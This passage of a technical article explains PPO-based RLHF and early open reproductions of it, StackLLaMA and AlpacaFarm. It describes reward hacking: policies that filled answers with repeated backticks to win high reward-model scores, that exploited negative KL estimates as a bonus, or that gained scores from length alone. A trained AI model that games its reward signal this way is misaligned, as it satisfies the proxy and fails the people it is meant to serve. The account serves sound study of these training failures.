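# Early open attempts to reproduce PPO-based RLHF and why they struggled

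## How PPO-based RLHF works and what was public in early 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and then ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI chose was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. During 2023, researchers at universities and at companies far smaller than OpenAI tried to get the same method working on models that outsiders could download. Training runs collapsed, reward models gave high scores to bad answers, and memory ran out. By the end of the year, many open projects had dropped PPO for simpler methods. It is hard to say whether PPO itself was at fault, because the method has many parts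 and several can fail without any visible error.

Teams trying to reproduce RLHF hoped to match large gains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For a reproduction, the more relevant result is that InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model trained only on example answers, because that margin is roughly what the reward model and PPO added.

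### From example answers to a reward model

A pretrained language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the internet. It has not been trained to do what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts in the same style. OpenAI addressed this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on those answers with the same next-token objective. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model.

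Imitation has a limit, though. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the next-token objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. People can easily tell the two apart, so the next stage collects their judgments. It asks for comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The basic unit is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt.

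A reward model turns these pairs into a score for any answer. It is itself a language model, with the final layer, the one that would predict the next token, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

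Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model implies a 69% chance that a person would pick the first answer. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the person really made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y preferred) − r(x, y rejected))

The loss on this pair is 0.37 if the labeler picked the first answer and 1.17 if the labeler picked the second. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards each other, and repeated updates eventually reverse their order.

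The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. They also found that the reward model overfitted quickly when it saw the data more than once, and they trained it for a single pass.

OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. Even a reward model that agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another will therefore disagree with them on more than one pair in four, and the next stage optimizes for its scores, including the wrong ones.

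### The reward and its penalty

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no human-written answers. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts. The language model being trained, now called the policy, samples an answer (a rollout) for each prompt. The reward model scores the rollout, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and a policy that searches hard enough will find strange text to which it happens to give a high score. Reward over-optimization is the name for the outcome: the reward model's score rises while quality as judged by people falls. The usual defence is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution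 lies from another.) With π for the policy's probabilities and π₀ for the reference model's, the quantity to maximize is the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text on which the reward model trained and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

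Results are sensitive to β. Using the same reward model and starting point, Stiennon and colleagues ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 when β was 0.10, 9.4 when it was 0.07 and 19.0 when it was 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed that runs that differed only in random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen value.

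The penalty does not remove over-optimization. In the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress was specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, which put projects with small budgets at a disadvantage.

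### One answer through a training step

The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, but the policy generates the answer token by token. To estimate how much each token contributed to that score, PPO uses a value model (or critic), which predicts the reward still to come from each point in an answer. A token's advantage is how much higher the reward after it was than the value model predicted.

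In this example, the policy is partway through training and answers the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and an end-of-text marker. The reward model scores the answer 1.2, and β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs. The other numbers are invented.

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | KL term | Reward | Value model's prediction before the token | Advantage |
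|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.055 | −0.055 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| full stop | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.011 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.020 | 1.180 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Every token's reward includes a KL term, −β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the SFT model's. "Paris" gets the largest penalty because the policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to open with it. The full stop gets a tiny bonus because the policy is less likely than the SFT model to produce it. Averaged over many rollouts, though, the term can only lower the reward. The score of 1.2 is added only at the last token, so the rewards for the first two tokens don't directly reflect that the answer was good.

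Generalized advantage estimation passes information about later rewards back to earlier tokens. It starts by computing a temporal-difference error at each token, which is the reward there plus the value model's next prediction, minus its previous one.

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the prediction just before token t, and the prediction after the end of the answer counts as zero. For the three tokens the surprises are 0.345, −0.089 and 0.380. The advantage adds up the surprises from the current token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

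Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ sets how much a later reward is worth now. All three OpenAI papers effectively set it to 1, which makes sense when the score comes at the very end, because at γ = 0.99 only 5% of the score would reach the first token of a 300-token answer. The parameter λ sets how much to rely on the value model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe it as controlling the trade-off between bias and variance. At λ = 0 each token gets only its own surprise, so any error in the value model goes straight into the update. In the example, the full stop would then get −0.09, and the policy would learn to avoid it just because the value model's prediction dipped afterwards. At λ = 1 each token gets the whole remaining reward minus the prediction. This is unbiased but noisy, because one unlucky token late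 in an answer changes the credit of every token before it.

The table uses λ = 0.95, as Stiennon and colleagues did. For the "Paris" token the sum is 0.345 + 0.95 × (−0.089) + 0.95² × 0.380, or 0.60. That setting suited summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. But 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so in a long chat answer the sums for early tokens depend almost entirely on what the value model predicts along the way. A poor value model would do more damage there than in their summarization work.

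Now the policy can change. Let ρₜ be the probability that the updated policy gives to token t, divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the rollout. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

where the clip function holds ρₜ between the two limits. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. "Paris" has a positive advantage, so the update raises its probability, but above 0.72 (1.2 times the original 0.60) the objective stops growing and there is nothing more to gain from this rollout. For a token with a negative advantage the gain stops once the probability has fallen by a fifth. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of "Paris" had dropped to 0.30, the unclipped term would apply and push it back up. Some tokens escape the limit altogether: the end marker already stands at 0.90, and no probability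 can reach 1.08.

On the first update after sampling, ρₜ equals 1 everywhere and the clip does nothing. It can take effect on later updates because PPO takes several steps on each batch of rollouts. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 512 answers at a time, split them into eight smaller batches and went through them once, while Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times. The clip compares the policy with itself a few steps earlier, so the policy can still drift a long way over thousands of small, clipped updates. The KL penalty, which newcomers easily confuse with the clip, measures the distance from the SFT model over the whole run.

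The value model learns from the same rollout. Its predictions of the reward to follow each point were 0.50, 0.90 and 0.80, and the actual rewards were 1.136, 1.191 and 1.180. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the actual reward. The policy then generates new answers and the cycle repeats. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 rollouts.

### Four models at once

A training step therefore needs four models, and the usual setup keeps them all loaded.

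| Model | Starts from | Changes during PPO | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Writes the rollouts; the finished product |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Gives the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Preference training | No | Gives each finished answer one score |
| Value model | Reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward still to come at every token |

The value model could share its weights with the policy to save memory, but Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because early updates to the value predictions would otherwise partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used reward and value models of 6 billion parameters for every policy, even the one with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training the largest reward models was unstable. Outsiders could save less this way because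 their policies were often that small already, and they had trouble fitting all four models onto hardware they could afford.

The parts also depend on one another. Zheng and colleagues, a group at Fudan University and ByteDance, wrote that a successful run needs an accurate reward model, a careful search over settings, and a sound implementation of PPO. When a run fails, the researcher can rarely tell from the final score alone which of these was missing.

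### What an outsider could use in early 2023

OpenAI had published one complete training program, *lm-human-preferences* (2019), the code for the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. It trains a reward model from human labels and then trains a policy against it. The code was poorly suited to work on chatbots. It depends on version 1.13.1 of TensorFlow, a machine learning library that most language-model researchers had since left for PyTorch. OpenAI tested it only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while the paper's experiments used a model six times that size. The code also leaves out the collection of new labels while the policy trains, which mattered in the paper's summarization task. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. Researchers still came back to the code later because it showed how OpenAI had settled many small choices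 that papers tend to skip.

OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) provides 64,832 comparisons between summaries, along with code for running the trained 1.3-billion-parameter models. Users could sample summaries and score them, but the instructions give no commands for training. OpenAI released less for *InstructGPT* (2022). Its public repository contains a description of the model, samples of its output and the instructions given to labelers. The paper lists learning rates, batch sizes, β, ε and the size of every dataset, so outsiders knew most of the settings that had worked for GPT-3, but they didn't have the program, weights or data.

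For general conversation, the main public source of preference pairs was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the paper by Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations for the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The helpfulness data came out with the paper in April 2022 and the harmlessness data later. Zheng and colleagues trained on 118,000 helpfulness pairs and 42,000 harmlessness pairs. Bai and colleagues warned that the harmlessness conversations get worse as they go on, because the worker always picked the more harmful reply, which makes them useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably poor for teaching good behaviour.

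Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Zheng and colleagues, open models of this kind quickly brought outside groups as far as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the cost of repeated failed runs kept most from going on to RLHF. LLaMA was only a pretrained model, so anyone who wanted to run PPO on it first had to make an SFT model and a reward model.

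Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a guide from December 2022, also listed three newer PyTorch libraries: TRL, its larger offshoot trlX, and RL4LMs. Two of the three were still under heavy development. Outsiders could therefore start a PPO run without writing the algorithm themselves, but they had no InstructGPT code to compare a library with.

The largest gap was in human preference data. The guide estimated that a reward model usually needed about 50,000 labeled preferences, probably more than academic labs could afford, and counted only one large public preference dataset for a general language model, Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic could also collect new labels as their models changed. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed, and Bai and colleagues updated theirs about once a week with comparisons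 of the latest model's replies. An outsider with HH-RLHF and LLaMA had a fixed set of labels on text written by Anthropic's models. The reward model would have to judge a different model's answers from the first rollout on, without labelers to correct it as those answers changed.

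## StackLLaMA: PPO on LLaMA 7B with Stack Exchange votes

*StackLLaMA* worked around the shortage of human labels by using judgments that people had already made for other reasons. Hugging Face published the guide, by Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and colleagues, on 5 April 2023, less than two months after Meta released LLaMA. The guide took the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA through all three stages of RLHF, with labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites whose users vote answers up or down. The team released the trained weights and the code, which became part of the TRL library, and described several of the failures they encountered.

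### Turning votes into preference pairs

Each answer first needed a score. Hugging Face took its rule from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count score −1. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2, and one with 30 scores 5. The logarithm flattens differences between popular answers, so anything from 11 to 21 upvotes scores 4. Hugging Face's processed dataset, *StackExchange Paired*, keeps only pairs in which one answer scores higher, so two answers that both score 4 don't form a pair. At the low end, one upvote scores 1 and two score 2, so some preference pairs depend on a single vote.

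The dataset includes at most ten pairs per question. Without that cap, a question with 30 answers could supply up to 435 pairs, and a few popular questions would dominate training. Hugging Face also converted the web pages from HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format that uses three backticks to mark the start and end of a code block.

Votes differ from the judgments of paid labelers, who compare answers side by side. An early answer has more time to collect votes than a late one, whatever its quality. SHP, a similar dataset of Reddit comments, counts a higher score as a preference only when the higher-scoring comment is the newer one, since an older comment's lead might reflect visibility, according to the dataset's description on DagsHub. StackLLaMA's formula does not correct for an answer's age.

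### The SFT model and the reward model

Hugging Face then trained LLaMA for a few thousand steps on Stack Exchange text, with the ordinary next-token objective. Updating all 7 billion weights would have needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has, so the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights. To adapt a large weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their scaled product to W. The narrow dimension of B and A, called the rank, was 16. Afterward, the team merged the additions into the original weights to make the SFT model.

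Hugging Face trained the reward model with LoRA too, at rank 8, in one pass over 100,000 preference pairs. On 50,000 other pairs, the model picked the higher-rated answer 67% of the time. The team acknowledged that this sounds low but argued that the task is very hard even for human annotators. It gave no figure for human accuracy.

The 67% is not far below the 72% of InstructGPT's reward models, but a rule that ignores what an answer says gets more than half of the way from chance to 67%. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 pairs from the same Stack Exchange source and found that always choosing the longer answer is right 59.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

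### PPO with a shared base

PPO normally keeps four models in memory, but Hugging Face made two of them share weights. The policy consisted of the SFT model, frozen and stored at 8 bits per weight, plus new trainable LoRA matrices. The same frozen weights, without the LoRA matrices, served as the reference model. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes the same arrangement.

TRL also saved memory on the value model. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the library's reference page, the trainer expects a language model with a "value head", an extra output layer that replaces a separate value model. The policy and value model then share nearly all their weights, which Stiennon and colleagues had avoided. Freezing the base model removes part of the risk they saw in sharing, since updates don't change the pretrained weights, but the same LoRA matrices still have to serve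 both the policy and the value model.

The final run took 20 hours on 24 A100 GPUs, and the average reward stopped rising after about 1,000 steps. Hugging Face said 8 GPUs could give decent results in about 20 hours, and with LoRA anyone could run the example on a single GPU, though slowly. Neither estimate includes the search for working settings. The released model came out of "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps", but the team did not say how many.

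### Why backticks earned a high reward

In a few runs the average reward suddenly rose, but when the team read the answers, most of the text was three backticks repeated over and over. From the reward curve alone, these would have looked like the best runs of the project.

This happened because Stack Exchange answers with code blocks usually get more votes than answers without them, so the preferred answer in many training pairs contained backticks. Rewarding backticks was an easy way to reduce the reward model's loss. Voters presumably liked the code because it solved the problem. Checking whether code solves a problem is much harder than detecting backticks, and a reward model that only detects backticks will still get many pairs right.

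The training data also contained almost nothing to correct this. People don't post answers made of backticks, so few if any pairs would have had such an answer losing to a sensible one. The reward model extrapolated its score for a page of backticks from answers in which backticks had been a good sign. PPO then samples answers from the policy and makes those with more backticks more likely because they score higher, so the next batch contains even more backticks.

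Hugging Face saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general. But the penalty only reduces the reward for the exploit. With β at 0.2, an answer whose log-probability is 10 higher under the policy than under the reference model loses 2 points of reward. If the backticks add more than 2 points to the reward model's score, they still increase the net reward.

A run can also drift towards code without collapsing. Singhal and colleagues trained a LLaMA 7B policy on Stack Exchange votes and published a few of its answers from before and after PPO. One question was how to detect an unplugged power cord in Symbian, an old operating system for phones. Before PPO, the model replied with little more than a list of links. Afterwards, it gave a long, confident answer with function names and a line of code, but the answer was for Android.

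### How a distance becomes negative

The second failure came from the KL penalty. A true KL divergence is never negative, but some StackLLaMA runs logged negative values, and training became unstable.

TRL does not compute the full divergence by default. It uses only the log-ratios of the tokens in each rollout, and a single token can give a negative number, as with the full stop that earned a tiny bonus in the "Paris" example. The average still comes out right as long as the tokens are fair samples from the policy. For one token a, with π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model as before, that average is

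Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)] ≥ 0

Many text generators don't sample fairly, however. They alter the policy's distribution first, usually to make the text read better. If q(a) is the altered distribution, the average becomes

Σ q(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

and this can fall as far below zero as the policy's probabilities allow.

One such alteration is top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens. In the invented example below, the vocabulary has four tokens and k is 2.

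| Token | Reference model's probability | Policy's probability | Chance of being drawn | Logarithm of policy over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0 | +1.57 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0 | +1.57 |

The policy has spread its probability almost evenly, and its true KL divergence from the reference model is 0.47. But rollouts never include C and D, the tokens that would show the change, and each token they do include contributes −0.55 to the estimate. A 100-token answer therefore has an estimated KL of −55, even though the reference model would have produced exactly the same text with the same setting.

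A minimum length has a similar effect. Until the answer reaches that length, the generator blocks the end-of-text token and chooses among the others. If the policy puts 99% of its probability on the blocked token, all the other tokens share the last 1%. A token with a probability of 0.30 under the reference model might then have 0.003 under the policy, which gives a log ratio of log(0.01), or −4.6, for that one token.

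Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the TRL documentation, gets this case backwards. It describes a policy that gives the end marker a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones, which would push the estimate up. A user's question on the company's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes another version of the FAQ that describes the case correctly and also lists a third cause. When a model generates several answers at once, the software pads the finished ones until the longest is done. If the training code doesn't ignore the padding, the policy can lower the padding's probability and push the estimate down without changing any answer.

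The reward subtracts β times the KL estimate, so a negative estimate becomes a bonus. With β = 0.2, an estimate of −10 adds 2 to the reward. That is almost three times the 0.69 gain that Singhal and colleagues reported from an entire PPO run on Stack Exchange questions, which raised their reward model's average score from 0.05 to 0.74. Hugging Face warned that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for the policy than learning the behavior the reward model is meant to encourage.

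TRL's default way of setting β does not help much. It starts at 0.2 and then adjusts β to hold the KL near a target of 6, following a controller from Ziegler and colleagues. Lambert, one of StackLLaMA's co-authors, gives the rule in his lecture slides:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e), where e is (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

A negative KL is far below the target, so e is −0.2 and β shrinks by 2% at each update, as if the policy had stayed too close to the reference model. This reduces both the unearned bonus and the penalty on real drift. TRL's developers removed the controller in a later rewrite.

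### The recommended settings, and a case they may not explain

The remedy in the *Training FAQ* is to switch off everything that comes between the policy's probabilities and the tokens drawn from them.

| Setting | Recommended value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `min_length` | −1 | Leaves the end marker available from the start |
| `top_k` | 0.0 | Turns off top-k sampling |
| `top_p` | 1.0 | Turns off nucleus sampling, which also discards unlikely tokens |
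| `do_sample` | True | Draws tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest |
| `pad_token_id` | The end-of-text token | Supplies padding for models that have no padding token |
| `max_new_tokens` | 32 | Limits the length of an answer; users choose their own value |

TRL later added other ways to calculate the penalty. According to the *PPO Trainer* page, users can take the absolute value of each token's estimate, so that a negative estimate also reduces the policy's reward, or compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary. Either option would have removed the bonus. In the top-k example, the first gives 0.55 per token and the second gives the true value of 0.47.

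As of April 2023, Hugging Face did not know why the training loss sometimes spiked, which could destabilize the rest of the run. TRL later added a safeguard that skips a batch if the average ratio of the updated policy's probabilities to those at sampling time exceeds a threshold, 10 by default.

Both warnings appear in a later post on the company's forum, *Unstable PPO training*. The user was training Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with rewards from a model that judged whether a passage answers a question. TRL reported an average ratio of about 2.4 quadrillion and skipped the batch. It then reported a KL of −5529.82 and printed a warning to check the generation settings. At β = 0.2, that estimate would add about 1,100 to the reward. Soon afterwards the run produced NaN (not-a-number) values and crashed.

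The user tried a different numerical format, an explicit end marker and a minimum length, though by the FAQ's account a minimum length could only have made things worse. A lower learning rate delayed the crash but didn't prevent it. Nobody in the thread found the cause. A ratio in the quadrillions suggests that the calculation had already broken down, so the negative KL may have been a symptom and not something the policy had learned to exploit. Besides sampling, the cause could also involve the Adam optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) drew attention to this optimizer.

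The *Training FAQ* gives general advice for debugging cases like this. It recommends watching the average reward and the KL, because the loss is a poor measure of progress in reinforcement learning. The KL should ideally stay between 0 and 10. Users should start from a working example with a small model and a simple reward, then change it gradually, because if they change everything at once they won't know which change caused a failure. They should also test the reward model on extreme cases where the correct ranking is obvious. If the score depends mostly on the question, which the policy cannot change, they can subtract the score of the question alone.

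Reading the model's answers is probably the most valuable item on the list. The backtick runs scored very well on average reward, the first metric to watch according to the FAQ, but a quick look at the text was enough to see the problem.

### Whether PPO had improved the model

The guide shows a rising reward curve and one sample answer, which Hugging Face called coherent while warning readers not to trust the advice in it. It does not compare the PPO model with the SFT model, or either of them with any other model. Hugging Face told readers that they "must evaluate" a trained model before real use and suggested having people rank the outputs of different versions, but left that work to them. *Llama-se-rl-peft*, the description Hugging Face published with the final weights, lists intended uses and known risks but no test results, and the TRL documentation refers readers to the guide for "evaluation".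 A reader in April 2023 could confirm little more than that PPO had raised the score from a reward model that was wrong on one pair in three.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk did measure a similar setup at a much smaller scale. In *Reinforcement Learning for Question Answering in Programming domain using Public Community Scoring*, they used Stack Overflow scores and PPO to train the 125-million-parameter version of GPT Neo, an older open model. They reported results comparable to those of the 2.7-billion-parameter version and found that standard text-similarity metrics are a poor way to judge programming answers.

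In October 2023, Singhal and colleagues published the closest test of StackLLaMA's recipe. They started from Hugging Face's Stack Exchange SFT model and used TRL, LoRA at rank 16 and 100,000 preference pairs based on votes. Their reward model reached 70% accuracy. They found that the KL coefficient and the batch size mattered most for stability, and settled on a β of 0.04, a fifth of TRL's default. Each PPO run took about 32 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for StackLLaMA's final run. By late 2023, a university group could run this recipe reliably on two GPUs.

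Singhal and colleagues judged the results with a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The panel preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time, a modest gain. They then replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length of 250 tokens. PPO with that reward won 59% of the time. Sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest, without any reinforcement learning, won 57%. They acknowledged that the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, so even the 58% could overstate the improvement.

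The reward model had learned something besides length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, about half of the gain in reward remained. They also trained a new reward model on a subset of the vote pairs in which longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Its accuracy was lower, at 61.9%, but PPO with this reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and the annotators preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. The PPO algorithm was the same in both runs, so on this task much of the shortfall came from the preference data.

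## AlpacaFarm: comparing PPO with simpler methods on simulated and human feedback

The StackLLaMA guide left open whether PPO had improved its model. Seven weeks later, a team based mostly at Stanford University published an experiment that could answer this in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). The team named three obstacles to open research on RLHF: human preference data was expensive, and there were no trustworthy ways to evaluate results and no reference implementations. To cut the cost, they used OpenAI's models as simulated annotators, then repeated the main experiments with paid human labelers to check whether the results held. With human feedback, PPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 44% to 55%, more than any other method they tested that way.

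That result was uncertain in early 2023. According to Dubois and colleagues, OpenAI had recently revealed that only one model in its instruction-following series, text-davinci-003 (Davinci003), had used PPO, and some people had begun to question how much reinforcement learning mattered.

### Simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm builds on the data for Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model, which had 52,000 instructions with answers written by Davinci003. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of these examples to make the SFT model. For the preference pairs, they sampled answers to another 10,000 instructions from the SFT model itself, so unlike the pairs in HH-RLHF, these contained the model's own answers. A further 20,000 unlabeled instructions served as prompts for PPO.

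A simulated annotator labels a pair by showing one of OpenAI's models the instruction and both answers and asking which is better. The team wrote 13 of these annotators: five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. They also differ in prompt format, worked examples and the number of pairs the model labels at once. One GPT-4 annotator has instructions to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones.

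The models often favored whichever answer came first, so the team randomized the order. Because ChatGPT also tended to reply that neither answer was better, the team lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and asked for the choice in a structured format.

For training, the team also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of people. It did this by replacing half of the labels with random ones, which match the originals half the time. OpenAI's models therefore had to label only half of the pairs, which cut the price from $12 to $6 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

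The human labelers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The team tested 34 candidates on 25 questions, kept the 16 who agreed with its own judgments more than 70% of the time, and paid them a median of $21 an hour. It later dropped one labeler whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Labelers marked one answer as only slightly better in about 18% of pairs, but the team trained on these labels the same way as the others.

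Dubois and colleagues compared each kind of annotator with the majority vote of several people. They also measured how often an annotator's label differed from the majority of other labels from the same source.

| Annotator | Agreement with the human majority | Labels that differ from the source's own majority |
|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 66% | 35% |
| Pool of 13, used for evaluation | 65% | 26% |
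| Pool of 13 with flipped labels, used for training | About 58% | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | Above 65% | 10% |

The 58% is the average of 65% agreement with people on half of the labels and 50% on the other half, which are decided by coin toss. By the usual standard, a single GPT-4 prompt is the best annotator in the table, since it agrees with people more often than the pool does and rarely contradicts itself. The team still rejected it for the simulator because its consistency changed the outcome of the experiments.

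For evaluation, the team assembled 805 instructions from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. A model's win rate is the share of these instructions on which the judge prefers its answer to Davinci003's. The team also tested models on 200 real requests that people had typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca in March 2023, which it could not publish. Models' simulated win rates on these requests closely tracked those on the public set (R² = 0.97). Both sets consist of fairly simple requests with no follow-up questions.

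The human labels for training cost about $3,000, and having people evaluate one model cost another $242. In simulation, the labels and one evaluation cost a total of $70. According to Dubois and colleagues, training the SFT and reward models added $62.88 in rented computing, and the best PPO run added another $62.88. The whole simulated process cost a little under $200 and took less than a day.

### The methods

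Every method in the comparison starts from the same SFT model. Two of the original six train directly on the preference pairs:

- **Binary FeedME** continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair and discards the rejected one. It adapts a method that OpenAI had described.
- **Binary reward conditioning** trains on both answers, with a marker in front of each to show whether it won or lost. At generation time, the prompt includes the marker for winning answers.

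The other four train a reward model on the pairs and then try to obtain answers that it scores highly:

- **Best-of-n sampling** draws n answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest score. It involves no further training, but every reply costs n times as much to generate.
- **Expert iteration** collects the winners of best-of-n sampling on the unlabeled instructions and fine-tunes the SFT model on them. The team did this for one round, with n = 16.
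- **Quark** sorts the policy's answers into groups by reward and trains on the top group, with a KL penalty. It repeats this as the policy changes.
- **PPO** is the standard RLHF method, with a KL penalty against the SFT model.

The team later added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's creators published it later in the same month as AlpacaFarm. The NeurIPS version of the AlpacaFarm paper leaves it out, and the slides Dubois and colleagues presented in October 2023 still list only the original six methods.

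### PPO came first with human judges

The table below gives win rates for two sets of models, each with its own PPO model. The models in the simulated column were trained on simulated labels and evaluated by simulated judges, while humans provided the labels and judgments for those in the human column.

| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
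| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on all 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | Not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of the improvement over plain LLaMA, and five times as many examples did not help further. But Davinci003 wrote those examples and was also the baseline in the evaluation, so the SFT model was trained to imitate the model it was compared against. PPO was the only training method that raised the win rate against Davinci003 above 50% with human judges.

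With 805 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. PPO's 10.8-point lead over the model it started from is far too large to be due to chance. Its 4.4-point lead over best-of-1024 is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are independent.

Best-of-n helps test the reward model separately because it uses the same one as PPO but no reinforcement learning. Keeping the best of 16 answers raised the human win rate above the SFT model's, to 51%, so the reward model had learned something about what people prefer. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 brought no further improvement.

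Expert iteration avoids generating 16 answers every time the model is used, but it provided little of the same benefit. With human feedback, its win rate was 1.4 points above the SFT model's, which is within the margin of error. Generating 16 answers for each of 20,000 instructions also took around four hours on the team's eight-GPU machine, twice as long as the best PPO run. Quark raised the average reward during training but not the win rate.

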